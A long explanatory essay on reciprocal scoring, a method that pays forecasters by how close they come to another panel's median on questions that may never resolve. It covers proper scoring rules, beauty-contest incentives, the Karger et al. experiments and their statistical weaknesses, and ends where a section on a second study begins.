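# Reciprocal scoring: rewarding forecasts on questions that may never resolve

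## The problem of unresolvable questions and how reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring pays people for forecasts on questions whose answers may never be known. Forecasters earn more the closer their forecasts are to the median forecast of a separate group, so an organiser can settle the payments as soon as everyone has answered. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* for forecasting long-run outcomes and the effects of government policies. A year later, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 forecasters estimated the chances of global catastrophes, used it for questions about the years after 2030. The method's obvious weakness is that it rewards forecasters for working out what other people think, and it takes an argument to show that this also gives them a reason to find out what is true.

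### How tournaments pay for accuracy

A forecasting tournament asks many people for probabilities on the same questions, waits for the outcomes, and then pays or ranks the forecasters using a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. A poorly chosen rule can reward exaggeration. For example, an organiser might penalise each forecaster by the distance between forecast and outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who thinks rain has a 70% chance would then expect to lose 0.42 by saying so, but only 0.30 by saying that rain is certain.

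A proper scoring rule removes that temptation because forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs. His score is the squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, or (*p* − *y*)², and lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, so a person who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% raises the expected penalty to 0.30, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. A forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The report does not affect the first term, and the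 second is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

Adding up such scores over many questions also shows who is good at forecasting. Superforecasters are people with top records in earlier tournaments of short-run questions, usually the best 2% of the field. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters typically stayed in the top 2%, and that across all forecasters the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65. This is good evidence of lasting skill rather than luck on the questions those tournaments asked, which were mostly about politics and economics over fairly short periods, but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting the year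 2100.

### Questions that nobody can score

These scoring methods all require the outcome *y*. A question is unresolvable if nobody will ever observe its answer, or if the answer will come too late to reward forecasters.

Forecasters can still have an incentive to be honest when an answer may never turn up. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 schemes for eliciting beliefs that nobody can check, notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper when the organiser will apply it only with some probability. If forecasters judge ten scientific findings, and there is some chance that a laboratory will repeat at least one of the studies, they still do best by reporting honestly on all ten. But this works only if the chance of a payout does not depend on the answer and the payout would come while the forecaster still cares about it.

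When a question won't resolve for a century, any reward for forecasting it correctly comes too late to be a good incentive. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 blog post, illustrates this with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Even a trader who was sure to double their money on a contract about whether America will have a larger economy than China in 2100 would be making a bad investment, because doubling over eighty years is a return of less than 1% a year. Prizes and gains in reputation are also weak incentives when they are that far away. Delay also hurts learning, because forecasters who wait decades for a score cannot use it to correct their habits. When the XPT's organisers published the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, only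 the short-term questions, 38 of the tournament's 172, had known outcomes.

Extinction questions are worse, because whether the forecaster is paid does depend on the answer. Lehmann compares the problem to that of a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay when the quarter is over. The adviser is paid only if the firm survives, and so has every reason to report a probability of zero. The Brier score is proper for questions about rain, but here it creates the same incentive. A forecaster who puts human extinction at 5% can be penalized only if someone survives to impose the penalty, and then *y* is 0. The penalty is *p*², so the best report is zero, whatever the forecaster believes.

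Questions about the effects of untried policies are unresolvable for another reason. A government either adopts a policy or does not, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes.

Lehmann argues that if an organiser pays a flat fee for forecasts, a purely self-interested forecaster will not gather the evidence needed for an honest and careful answer, because doing so takes work and the fee is the same either way. Plenty of people do care about getting things right, so this overstates the case, but it explains why tournament designers want forecasters to have a stake in their answers.

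### Why ordinary conditional forecasts do not measure a policy

Karger and colleagues show why conditional forecasts fail to solve the problem of untried policies. Suppose an adviser in 2020 wants to know whether a federal mask mandate would save lives. The adviser asks forecasters how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks for at least three months, and how many will die if it does not. One of the two conditions will come true, so the organiser can score the matching forecast in the ordinary way. The difference between the two forecasts looks like the effect of the mandate.

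The difference between the forecasts with and without a mask mandate doesn't measure the mandate's effect, because severe outbreaks also make mandates more likely. Suppose a mild and a severe outbreak are equally likely, and without a mandate the mild one would kill 200,000 people and the severe one 500,000. Suppose also that a mandate cuts deaths by a tenth in either case, and that the government imposes one in 20% of mild outbreaks and 80% of severe ones. A perfectly informed forecaster would then predict 396,000 deaths with a mandate and 260,000 without. An official comparing the two forecasts would conclude that a mandate causes 136,000 extra deaths, when it would actually save 35,000 lives on average. Both forecasts are correct, but a mandate is evidence that the outbreak is severe, and this affects the forecasts more than the masks do.

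The 2021 paper addresses this problem by changing the question. Forecasters first give a baseline forecast for deaths, then a second forecast that assumes the mandate starts immediately and everything else stays equal in the short run. This lets them concentrate on epidemiology instead of the political circumstances in which a mandate would pass. Karger and colleagues acknowledge, in a footnote about policies in general, that the baseline includes some chance that the government will adopt the measure later anyway. The difference between the two forecasts therefore compares immediate action with the world as it stands. Comparing immediate action with inaction would require a third forecast that assumes no immediate action.

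The better question supposes that the policy is imposed overnight with all else equal. Nobody will observe that world, so the organiser can't score even the one forecast in the pair that an ordinary tournament could have scored. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives the example of a carbon tax. A steep tax may look useless in ordinary conditional forecasts if politicians are likely to pass it only after Florida is under water. Asking about immediate adoption removes that confusion but makes the forecast counterfactual, so the organiser needs something other than the actual outcome to score it against.

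### The 2021 procedure

Reciprocal scoring uses other forecasters as the target. In the form that Karger and colleagues recommend, an organiser proceeds as follows.

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records, ideally superforecasters, so that everyone taking part can expect careful work from everyone else.
2. Split them into two independent teams that do not communicate with each other.
3. Let the members of each team share evidence and argue among themselves, so that what one of them finds soon reaches the rest.
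4. Collect a forecast from every individual. For a quantity such as a death toll this can be a set of percentiles instead of one number.
5. Take the median of each team's forecasts.
6. Pay each person according to the squared distance between that person's forecast and the other team's median. The smaller the distance, the larger the prize.

If *f* is a forecaster's report and *m* is the other team's median, the penalty is (*f* − *m*)². This is the Brier score with the median in place of the outcome. The group that supplies the median is called the reference panel, and with two teams, each serves as the reference panel for the other. The scoring can also run in only one direction. In one of the two studies in the 2021 paper, members of the public earned prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. Lehmann describes a slightly different scheme, in which the payment depends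 on how close one group's median is to another's. The 2021 procedure scores each person's own forecast, so forecasters can't rely on their teammates for a good score.

Reciprocal scoring uses the median so that a few extreme answers don't move the target. Suppose the question is the probability of some catastrophe by 2100, and the five members of the other team say 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 3% and 10%. The median is 1% and the average is 2.9%. If the most worried member had said 50% instead of 10%, the average would have risen to 10.9%, but the median would still be 1%.

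Suppose a forecaster on the opposite team believes the probability is 5% but correctly expects the panel's median to be 1%. Under reciprocal scoring, the honest report of 5% incurs a penalty of (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016, while a report of 1% incurs none. If the question were one that resolves, the Brier score would favor the honest report by the same amount, because the forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.0475 for reporting 5% and 0.0491 for reporting 1%.

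Whether this pull towards 1% is a defect depends on why the forecaster believes 5%. The forecaster may have misread the evidence, in which case the pull corrects an error and improves the organiser's estimate. But the forecaster may also have seen something the panel missed, in which case the best-informed person in the tournament has a financial reason to keep quiet. The penalty is 0.0016 in both cases. Whether reciprocal scoring draws out accurate forecasts or only shared opinion depends on which case is more common, and on whether an organiser can make the first more common by choosing the forecasters and managing how they share evidence.

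A smaller problem is that squared distances barely reflect differences among very low probabilities. A forecaster who reports 0.1% when the panel's median is 1% is off by a factor of ten but loses only 0.000081, about a twentieth of what the 5% forecaster lost. For catastrophic risks, the whole dispute may be over whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a hundred. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues recommended that tournaments on existential risk switch to logarithmic scoring, another proper scoring rule. It is far more sensitive to differences among very low probabilities and imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

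### One forecast or two

People often use the name reciprocal scoring for two different designs, and results from one do not carry over automatically to the other.

The 2021 procedure uses a single-forecast design, in which each person submits one number. The organiser treats that number as the person's forecast, but awards the prize according to how well it predicts the panel's median. If the forecaster in the example believes 5% but submits 1% to improve the chance of winning, the results contain no record of the 5%. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a team's members agreed or only expected the same median.

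In a two-forecast design, people state their own belief and separately predict what the panel will say. Karger and colleagues called this "shadowing" in 2022. Each question that will take years to resolve is paired with a question about the other team's median, which the organiser can score almost immediately. The XPT used a similar design. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants gave their own forecasts for years after 2030 and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. With this design, the forecaster in the example can enter 5% for one forecast and 1% for the other without being penalised, and the disagreement stays on record.

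The companion question measures intersubjective accuracy, which is skill at predicting other people's forecasts. Researchers are interested in it as a quick way to identify good forecasters. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes these "meta-predictions" as almost as good a guide to who forecasts well as scores against actual results. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* gets a similar measure without a companion question, by comparing a person's forecast with the average of their peers' forecasts. But measuring skill is different from providing an incentive. When a question never resolves, the two-forecast design rewards only the prediction about the panel, not the forecaster's own belief about the event. This removes the reason to shade that belief towards the panel's, but the effort forecasters put into it then depends on conscience,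 or on how far the same work helps them predict the panel's median.

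## When predicting others leads to the truth, and when to common opinion

### The forerunners

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes gave a famous early example of guessing other people's answers, and meant it as a warning. He compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice wins a prize. A sensible competitor ignores their own taste and guesses what the others will pick, knowing that the others are guessing too. Economists now call any game of this kind a beauty contest.

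Later designers tried to put such guessing to use. In the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004, two players see the same picture and score when both type the same word. Rewarding people for giving similar answers is called output agreement. The game produced labels for over a hundred million images, but the labels can be vague. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" in case the partner doesn't know the species.

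In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, people give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, which gives someone with an unusual view a reason to state it. Lehmann notes that it needs many respondents and questions with fixed answer categories, and that in most tests researchers told people honesty would be rewarded without explaining the scoring.

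Proxy scoring, which Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017, is the method most similar to reciprocal scoring. It applies a proper scoring rule but replaces the outcome with a combination of other people's forecasts, such as their mean. Lehmann describes reciprocal scoring as a variation on proxy scoring, and also as output agreement in groups. The hope is that the median of a careful group will be a better guide to the truth than any one partner's answer.

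### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with a game. An organiser asks Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick Google search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They all win a large prize if their answers match, and nothing otherwise.

The game has three simple equilibria, where no player would gain by being the only one to change their answer: all three players say 0, all say 100 million, or all say 500 million. The organiser cannot tell which answer is the careful one, since that is what the organiser is trying to find out.

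To rule out the lazy equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one forecaster does, though not necessarily which one. They also assume that the prize is large enough to justify the effort, and that everyone believes careful people will arrive at the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling themselves. The same argument works with a million forecasters, even if only Anna is certain to do the modelling, because nobody wins the prize if a single forecast differs.

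But the paper's recommended procedure rewards forecasts for being close to a median, which one forecaster like Anna cannot move. If she says 500 million and her four teammates say 100 million, their median is still 100 million, and the other team does best by copying the Google search. She would have more influence on an average. Suppose each team has one Anna and four members who want to match the other team's average. If those four start at 100 million, each team's average is 180 million. When they move to 180 million, the average rises to 244 million, and this continues until everyone reaches 500 million. The median protects the target from an eccentric forecaster, but it also prevents a diligent one from correcting it. Reciprocal scoring therefore works only if forecasters expect most of the panel to do the work.

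The blogger Scott Alexander made a more general case for the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/1/21* (2021), before he had seen the paper. People who must coordinate without talking look for a Schelling point, an answer each expects the others to find obvious. Alexander suggests that the right answer is the easiest Schelling point to find. A probability is roughly what a smart person with certain information ought to estimate, so asking you to predict the estimate of someone equally smart with the same information is much like asking for your own.

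Alexander saw that people could also converge on "one thousand" because it is a round number. To prevent this, he proposed adding one outside expert's guess to the mix. His version of the contest rewarded closeness to the average, which a single expert's guess can shift. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, he argued that superforecasters avoid the problem because they are good, know that the others are good, and know that the others know it. This is a fair reason to expect them to aim for accuracy rather than a round number, but it still requires them to have the same information. Alexander gives the example of a forecaster who overhears Vladimir Putin planning to start a nuclear war tomorrow. That person could make a fortune in a prediction market but should keep quiet in a beauty contest.

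### The signal model and the evidence it leaves out

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for honesty. Let *θ* be the true answer. A forecaster chooses an amount of effort *e*, pays a cost *C*(*e*), and receives a signal drawn from a normal distribution with mean *θ* and variance 1/*e*, so more effort gives a more precise signal. The forecaster then reports *f* and receives the utility

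*U* = −*α*(*f* − *θ*)² − *π*(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*),

where *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts. The number *α* measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and *π* is the size of the prize for matching the others. For simplicity, the model uses the average instead of the median.

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives the best report:

*f* = (*α*E[*θ*] + *π*E[*f̄*]) / (*α* + *π*).

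This is a weighted average of what the forecaster thinks is true and what the forecaster expects others to say. The paper omits the division by *α* + *π*, which must be a slip. If *α* and *π* were both 1 and both expectations were 500 million, the formula without that division would give a report of a billion.

In this model, a forecaster whose signal is 500 million has no other evidence, so their E[*θ*] is 500 million. The other forecasters' signals scatter evenly around *θ*, so if the others report honestly, the forecaster's best guess of their average report is also 500 million. Because the two expectations are equal, the honest report is best whatever the weights. A larger prize then only encourages more effort, because a more precise signal is likely to be closer to both the truth and the other forecasts.

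The result depends on an assumption, which Karger and colleagues make in a footnote, that *θ* has a flat prior. This prior treats every possible value as equally likely before the signals arrive, which means the forecasters have no public information. Real forecasters of pandemic deaths have all read about the 1918 flu pandemic and have probably seen the same published estimates, and each knows that the others have too.

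Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analyse the standard beauty-contest model, which has both public and private evidence. The following example applies their formula to the numbers from Anna's game, though neither they nor Karger and colleagues work through it. Suppose public evidence points to 100 million deaths, and a forecaster's equally precise private evidence points to 500 million. The honest report is halfway between, at 300 million.

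Now suppose the forecaster cares only about matching the others and expects them to be honest. Each of the others will average the public figure of 100 million with their own private evidence. The forecaster does not know what that evidence is, but expects it to centre on the truth, for which the best estimate is 300 million. The forecaster therefore expects the others' reports to average 200 million, halfway between the two figures, and should report that number.

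If the others make the same calculation, 200 million is too high as well. Further rounds of reasoning give 150 million, then 125 million, and so on towards 100 million. Laboratory experiments with beauty-contest games suggest that people usually reason only a step or two ahead, so real forecasters might stop well before they reach 100 million. The equilibrium is the point where nobody wants to adjust further. Let *r* = *π*/(*α* + *π*) be the share of the forecaster's motivation that comes from matching. When the two kinds of evidence are equally precise, the equilibrium weight on private evidence is (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*).

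The second column below shows the resulting reports. In the third column, a team pools ten independent private findings that average 500 million, each as precise as the public evidence. The other team has its own evidence, which is as good as the first team's.

| Share of motivation from matching (*r*) | Report with one private finding | Report with ten pooled findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest report) | 300 million | 464 million |
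| 0.5 | 233 million | 433 million |
| 0.9 | 136 million | 300 million |
| approaching 1 | 100 million | 100 million |

Pooling evidence helps a lot when forecasters care about the truth as well as money. But as money becomes their only motive, the weight they give to private evidence falls toward zero, however good that evidence is. When money is the only motive (*r* = 1), even public evidence need not determine the forecast, because any number is an equilibrium if everyone expects everyone else to report it.

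The loss is worse for an organiser who averages many forecasts. Independent errors in private evidence tend to cancel out in the average, while an error in the public evidence shifts every forecast in the same direction. Morris and Shin show that such an organiser would want forecasters to give private evidence even more weight than an honest individual would, but the prize encourages them to give it less.

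A larger prize can therefore pay for more research, as Karger and colleagues say, but it also raises *r* and so reduces the influence of what the research finds. Morris and Shin add that people have less reason to spend money or effort on private evidence if they expect to give it little weight. Karger and colleagues borrowed their framework from a 2009 working paper by the economists Myatt and Wallace, *Endogenous information acquisition in coordination games*, in which players choose which sources to study. Players attend only to the clearest sources, even when those are not very accurate, and they use fewer sources as matching becomes more important. A forecaster in this position might study a well-known report that everybody can understand and skip a better but more obscure one.

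### Why common knowledge is the limit

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming normal distributions or any particular pattern of evidence. They study two players who earn more the closer their answers are to each other. Information is common knowledge when both players have it, both know that both have it, and so on without end. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which both players give the correct answer based only on their common knowledge. In the pandemic example, this answer is 100 million.

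They also prove that no payment scheme without access to the truth can guarantee anything better unless its designer makes assumptions about who knows what. If one player is well informed and the others know nothing, the others will report the same thing whatever that player has learned, so the organiser cannot use their reports to tell whether the informed player is being honest. Under any such scheme, players can also agree on an answer that reveals nothing. These limits apply to the whole family of methods, so it would be unfair to hold them against reciprocal scoring alone.

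Players do not always reach even the common-knowledge answer. Waggoner and Chen give an example with three possible situations, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The right answer is "star" in the first and "triangle" in the other two. One player can tell only whether the first situation holds, and the other can tell only whether the third does. They win if they agree. When the first player knows that the answer is "triangle", there is a 58% chance that it is the second situation, in which case the partner will think "star" more likely and say so. The first player therefore says "star" too, and the partner learns to do the same. Both end up always saying "star", even in the third situation, when both know that answer is wrong.

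This happens with questions about the most likely answer. Waggoner and Chen show that this kind of reasoning does converge on the common-knowledge answer when players report an expected value and lose money in proportion to the squared distance between their answers, as in reciprocal scoring. How good that answer is depends on how much the forecasters know in common, and it could be excellent for experts who have all read the same strong evidence.

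### Four ways to game the method

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest forecasters could undermine their method, and they discuss four ways forecasters might fail to work honestly and carefully.

A forecaster who believes, rightly or wrongly, that the other team is too optimistic about pandemics has a reason to report a more optimistic forecast than the one they believe. The organiser recruits people with strong track records so that nobody expects a bias, but a participant could reasonably admire superforecasters' work on elections and still suspect that they all underestimate unprecedented disasters.

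Forecasters may also have private information, such as the paper's example of an untranslated article in an uncommon language. To deal with this, Karger and colleagues rely on large teams that share their evidence. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster can safely use it.

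That figure is right only if each teammate's chance of finding the article is independent of the others', which is doubtful for an article that few people can read. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that nobody on the other team reads the language, and otherwise each member has a 20% chance of finding the article. Each person's overall chance is still 10%, but the whole team now misses it about half the time. If the article would move a forecast from 100 million to 500 million, the best report falls from 498 million to about 300 million.

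Someone who finds the article must also persuade many teammates, because one person changing their mind will hardly move the median of 50 forecasts. That may be easy with a plain fact but is much harder with a subtle argument, and disputes over long-run risks often depend on arguments. Alexander suggests that discouraging secret knowledge is a bit like banning insider trading, which people generally consider good. But those bans exist to protect other traders, whereas the organiser of a forecasting tournament wants to learn what the forecasters know.

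The third worry is laziness. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing people who value their reputation among teammates, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and having outside judges grade the written reasoning for creativity, rigour and accuracy. These measures could well produce careful work, but they would also do so if the organiser paid a flat fee for forecasts, so any success would be partly due to the judges and teammates rather than the scoring rule.

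The last is collusion, in which friends on opposite teams agree on their answers. The remedies are to keep team membership anonymous, monitor how forecasters reason, and use more than two teams or score people against randomly chosen members of other teams. Two friends on teams of 50 could also hardly move either team's median. Coordination without contact is a harder problem, such as when everyone reports the best-known published estimate. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple game that paid them according to each other's reports. The workers soon settled on dishonest reports that paid better, while people on fixed pay were more truthful. The game was unusually easy to exploit because players repeated it many times and honest answers took no effort, but the experiment shows that people can coordinate on profitable answers without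 a secret agreement.

### Scoring forecasters against someone who has seen their evidence

In the two-team procedure, the reference panel never sees the forecaster's private evidence. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) changes this by having forecasters report in sequence.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, adds their own evidence, and states a probability.
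2. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
3. The last report takes the place of the outcome. The organiser pays earlier forecasters according to how much they improved on the report just before theirs.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because too little new evidence arrives after their reports.

If the previous report is *p*, the new report is *q* and the final one is *z*, the payment is *z* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *z*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). A forecaster who raises the probability from 20% to 40% gains about 0.20 units if the market ends at 50% and loses about 0.09 units if it ends at 20%.

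A forecaster with unusual evidence no longer has to guess whether others will find it, because later forecasters can infer it from that forecaster's report and build on it. Someone who believes the event has a 30% chance, and honestly reports 30%, should expect later evidence to move the market up as much as down on average. Their best prediction of the final report is therefore also 30%.

Letting the last forecaster see earlier reports creates a new temptation to mislead that person. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market stands at 50% and the first forecaster's evidence will point to either 49% or 99%. The second forecaster knows almost nothing, and the organiser pays the first for agreement with the second. If the first sees the evidence for 49% and reports it honestly, the score is about −0.693. If the first claims 99% instead, the second also reports about 99%,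 and the first scores about −0.055. The lie scores better because this scoring rule rewards confident agreement more than uncertain agreement.

A liar loses money if enough people with independent evidence report between the lie and the end of the market, because their evidence outweighs the lie and the scoring penalizes the liar for moving the forecast in the wrong direction. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the greatest possible effect of a false report on the expected final forecast shrinks by a constant factor with each additional independent signal. With enough signals, each forecaster does best by being honest as long as the others are honest. Forecasters can still agree to repeat the same meaningless number, but then everyone after the first earns nothing from the scoring because nobody improves on the previous report.

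Srinivasan and colleagues also consider two separate markets, each scored against the other, much like the original two-team design. Here forecasters have no one to mislead but are again tempted to hedge towards shared beliefs. They gain very little from hedging if the other market contains enough independent evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues still prefer a single market, because splitting the forecasters leaves each market with only half of the evidence.

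These results rely on strong assumptions. Forecasters must be perfectly rational and start from a common prior, meaning they initially agree on how likely every outcome and piece of evidence is. Their signals must also be independent once the outcome is fixed. Ten people who have read the same flawed paper do not provide ten independent signals, so adding more of them will not correct the paper's errors. On questions such as extinction risk, where people disagree about how to interpret the evidence they already share, the common prior may be the least plausible assumption. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that independence may fail when evidence takes effort to gather, and say the most important next step is to test the design on real forecasters.

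Lehmann's 2025 review of the whole field similarly found the evidence for such mechanisms too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. Theorists have continued to revise the designs. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes self-resolving markets, which appeared at a leading economics and computation conference in 2025, as a promising approach, but objects that they assume a common prior and give the last trader great power. It also questions the assumption that traders do not care about the outcome and that their forecasts do not affect it, which may well be false for a policy that some of them support. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) adapts prediction markets to scientific questions so that gains and losses depend on the information that traders supply. In *Evidence Markets* (2026), traders can submit evidence as well as bets, and the market settles on that evidence instead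 of treating the final forecast as the truth. Someone with an untranslated article could then submit it, though the organiser would still need a way to check it.

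## What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues ran two studies of how people respond when paid to match a panel. Study 1 used short-run questions so the researchers could check reciprocal forecasts against what happened. Study 2 applied the method to untried policies, where nobody can check most of the answers.

### Study 1: ten questions with known answers

In June 2021 the researchers recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They asked participants to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave five percentiles, the numbers they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The researchers dropped people who rushed, failed comprehension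 or attention checks, or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284.

Everyone earned $5 and was randomly assigned a way to win one of five $100 prizes. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters answering the same questions. In a control group, a lottery decided who won.

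The main measure was the squared distance between a person's 50th-percentile forecast and the outcome, averaged over the ten questions. Karger and colleagues rescaled it so that the control group's average was 0 and its standard deviation was 1. Lower scores are better. The median scores are all below zero because a few wildly wrong forecasts raise the control group's average.

| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
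|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the central forecasts, the reciprocal group beat the control group (p = 0.001) and did about as well as the Brier group (p = 0.40). A p-value of 0.40 means that if the two methods worked equally well, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 40% of the time.

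That does not prove the methods are equally good. The reciprocal group's mean (rather than median) error was 0.06 higher than the Brier group's, and the published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.19. The Brier group's advantage over the control group was 0.18. The results are therefore consistent with reciprocal scoring being slightly better than Brier scoring, but also with it losing the whole benefit of paying for accuracy. To show equality, the researchers would have had to name the largest loss of accuracy they could accept and rule out anything bigger. In their registered plan, they predicted similar accuracy but specified only a test for a difference.

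The gain over the control group also looks less certain when judged by the averages. Karger and colleagues write that t-tests confirmed their results, but a simple t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.08 for this comparison. The rank-based test they chose in advance is probably the better guide, because a few absurd answers can't distort it. The gain is still small compared with the gap between the public and the superforecasters.

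### Were participants predicting the panel?

The reciprocal group's instructions said that superforecasters are very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Participants seem to have taken the advice. Their median forecast was closer to the superforecasters' than the Brier group's was on only three of the ten questions, and it should have been closer more often if they had been trying to predict what superforecasters in particular would say. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, the Brier group's 118,000 and the reciprocal group's 122,000.

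The study is therefore stronger evidence that people work harder when someone will judge them against experts than that they can predict those experts' forecasts. The time participants spent and the number of sources they consulted are both consistent with this. The median number of sources per question was 1.35 in the reciprocal group, 1.5 in the Brier group and 1 in the control group.

The advice may account for much of the effect. Lehmann calls assuring people that honesty pays, without explaining how the scoring works, the "intimidation method", and finds that it reliably improves answers whatever the scoring rule. He describes an experiment by Weaver and Prelec in which people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. Among people given the assurance, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. Study 1 is not a pure case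 of this method, because it explained its scoring in outline, with pictures. However, the comprehension question in the paper's appendix covers only whether a 25th percentile should be higher than a 5th, not how anyone wins a prize.

The control group also received different instructions, not just different prizes. Its members read that they should give opinions as if chatting with friends, while the other two groups read that the researchers were looking for new superforecasters and that winners could join future competitions. Status and a sense of being judged could account for some of the gain. The control group later read that the researchers would like to reward the most successful participants, which made the groups' instructions more alike and may have made the measured gain too small.

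Lehmann's main objection is that Study 1 had members of the public predict the forecasts of a panel far more skilled than they were, rather than having two similar groups predict each other's forecasts. If participants trusted the panel more than their own judgement, they had a stronger reason to search for the truth than they would have had with a panel of peers. Lehmann therefore considers the experiment closer to proxy scoring. He adds that skilled forecasters might respond differently and be better at colluding.

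According to the paper's methods section, the superforecasters on the panel were also competing for prizes based on actual outcomes, so they had an ordinary reason to be accurate. No panel can have this advantage on an unresolvable question. The reciprocal group, however, read that the superforecasters' scores would depend on matching one another. (Lehmann writes that participants learned nothing about how the panel was scored, but the instructions in the appendix do mention it.) Participants thus believed they were in something like a real reciprocal tournament, while the forecasts they were trying to match came from people rewarded for predicting outcomes.

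Private information also played little role in the questions. Every participant received a link to the same historical data for each question and had up to five minutes for research. The pull towards public information can do little harm when almost all useful evidence is public.

Awarding prizes to only the top five creates a different problem for both rewarded groups. Lehmann warns that such prizes distort any scoring rule, because a forecaster who needs to beat hundreds of others may do better with a bold guess than an honest one. The Brier group was therefore not a clean example of proper scoring either.

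### The fault in the percentile measure

On the second measure, which uses all five percentiles, the Brier group beat the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). Karger and colleagues calculated this measure by adding up the squared distances from each percentile to the outcome, which rewards ranges that are too narrow. The result therefore may not mean that reciprocal scoring made forecasts worse.

Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about the temperature in New York follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 degrees and a standard deviation of 10. The honest percentiles are about 64, 73, 80, 87 and 96. The expected penalty for reporting *x* is 100 + (*x* − 80)², whichever percentile *x* is supposed to be, so the forecaster minimizes the penalty by reporting 80 all five times. This gives an expected total penalty of 500, compared with about 1,100 for the honest percentiles. The researchers excluded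 people who gave identical percentiles on two or more questions, but someone could have kept nearly all of this gain by spreading the five reports over a degree or two.

A proper rule for percentiles must penalize forecasts that are too low differently from forecasts that are too high. For a 95th percentile, the usual penalty is 0.95 for each degree by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, and 0.05 for each degree by which it falls short. A forecaster then does best by naming a temperature that they think has a 5% chance of being exceeded. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, credits Jose and Winkler with developing proper rules of this kind in 2009, so such rules were available. However, *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) notes that people who dislike risk may not report their true percentiles under these rules.

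The Brier group's instructions taught people to narrow their ranges. They showed two forecasts with the same centre and explained that the narrower one would score better, though they also warned against overconfidence. The reciprocal group learned to match the width of the panel's ranges. Going by the group medians, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was narrower in the Brier group on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two. For new cases in India, it ran from about 74,000 to 158,000 in the Brier group and from 65,000 to 197,000 in the reciprocal group.

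The Brier group's advantage on this measure may therefore come from narrower ranges rather than better knowledge. Either group might have done better under a proper scoring rule. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem because each percentile has its own target, so a forecaster's 95th percentile scores highest when it is close to the panel's 95th.

### Study 2: ranking COVID-19 policies

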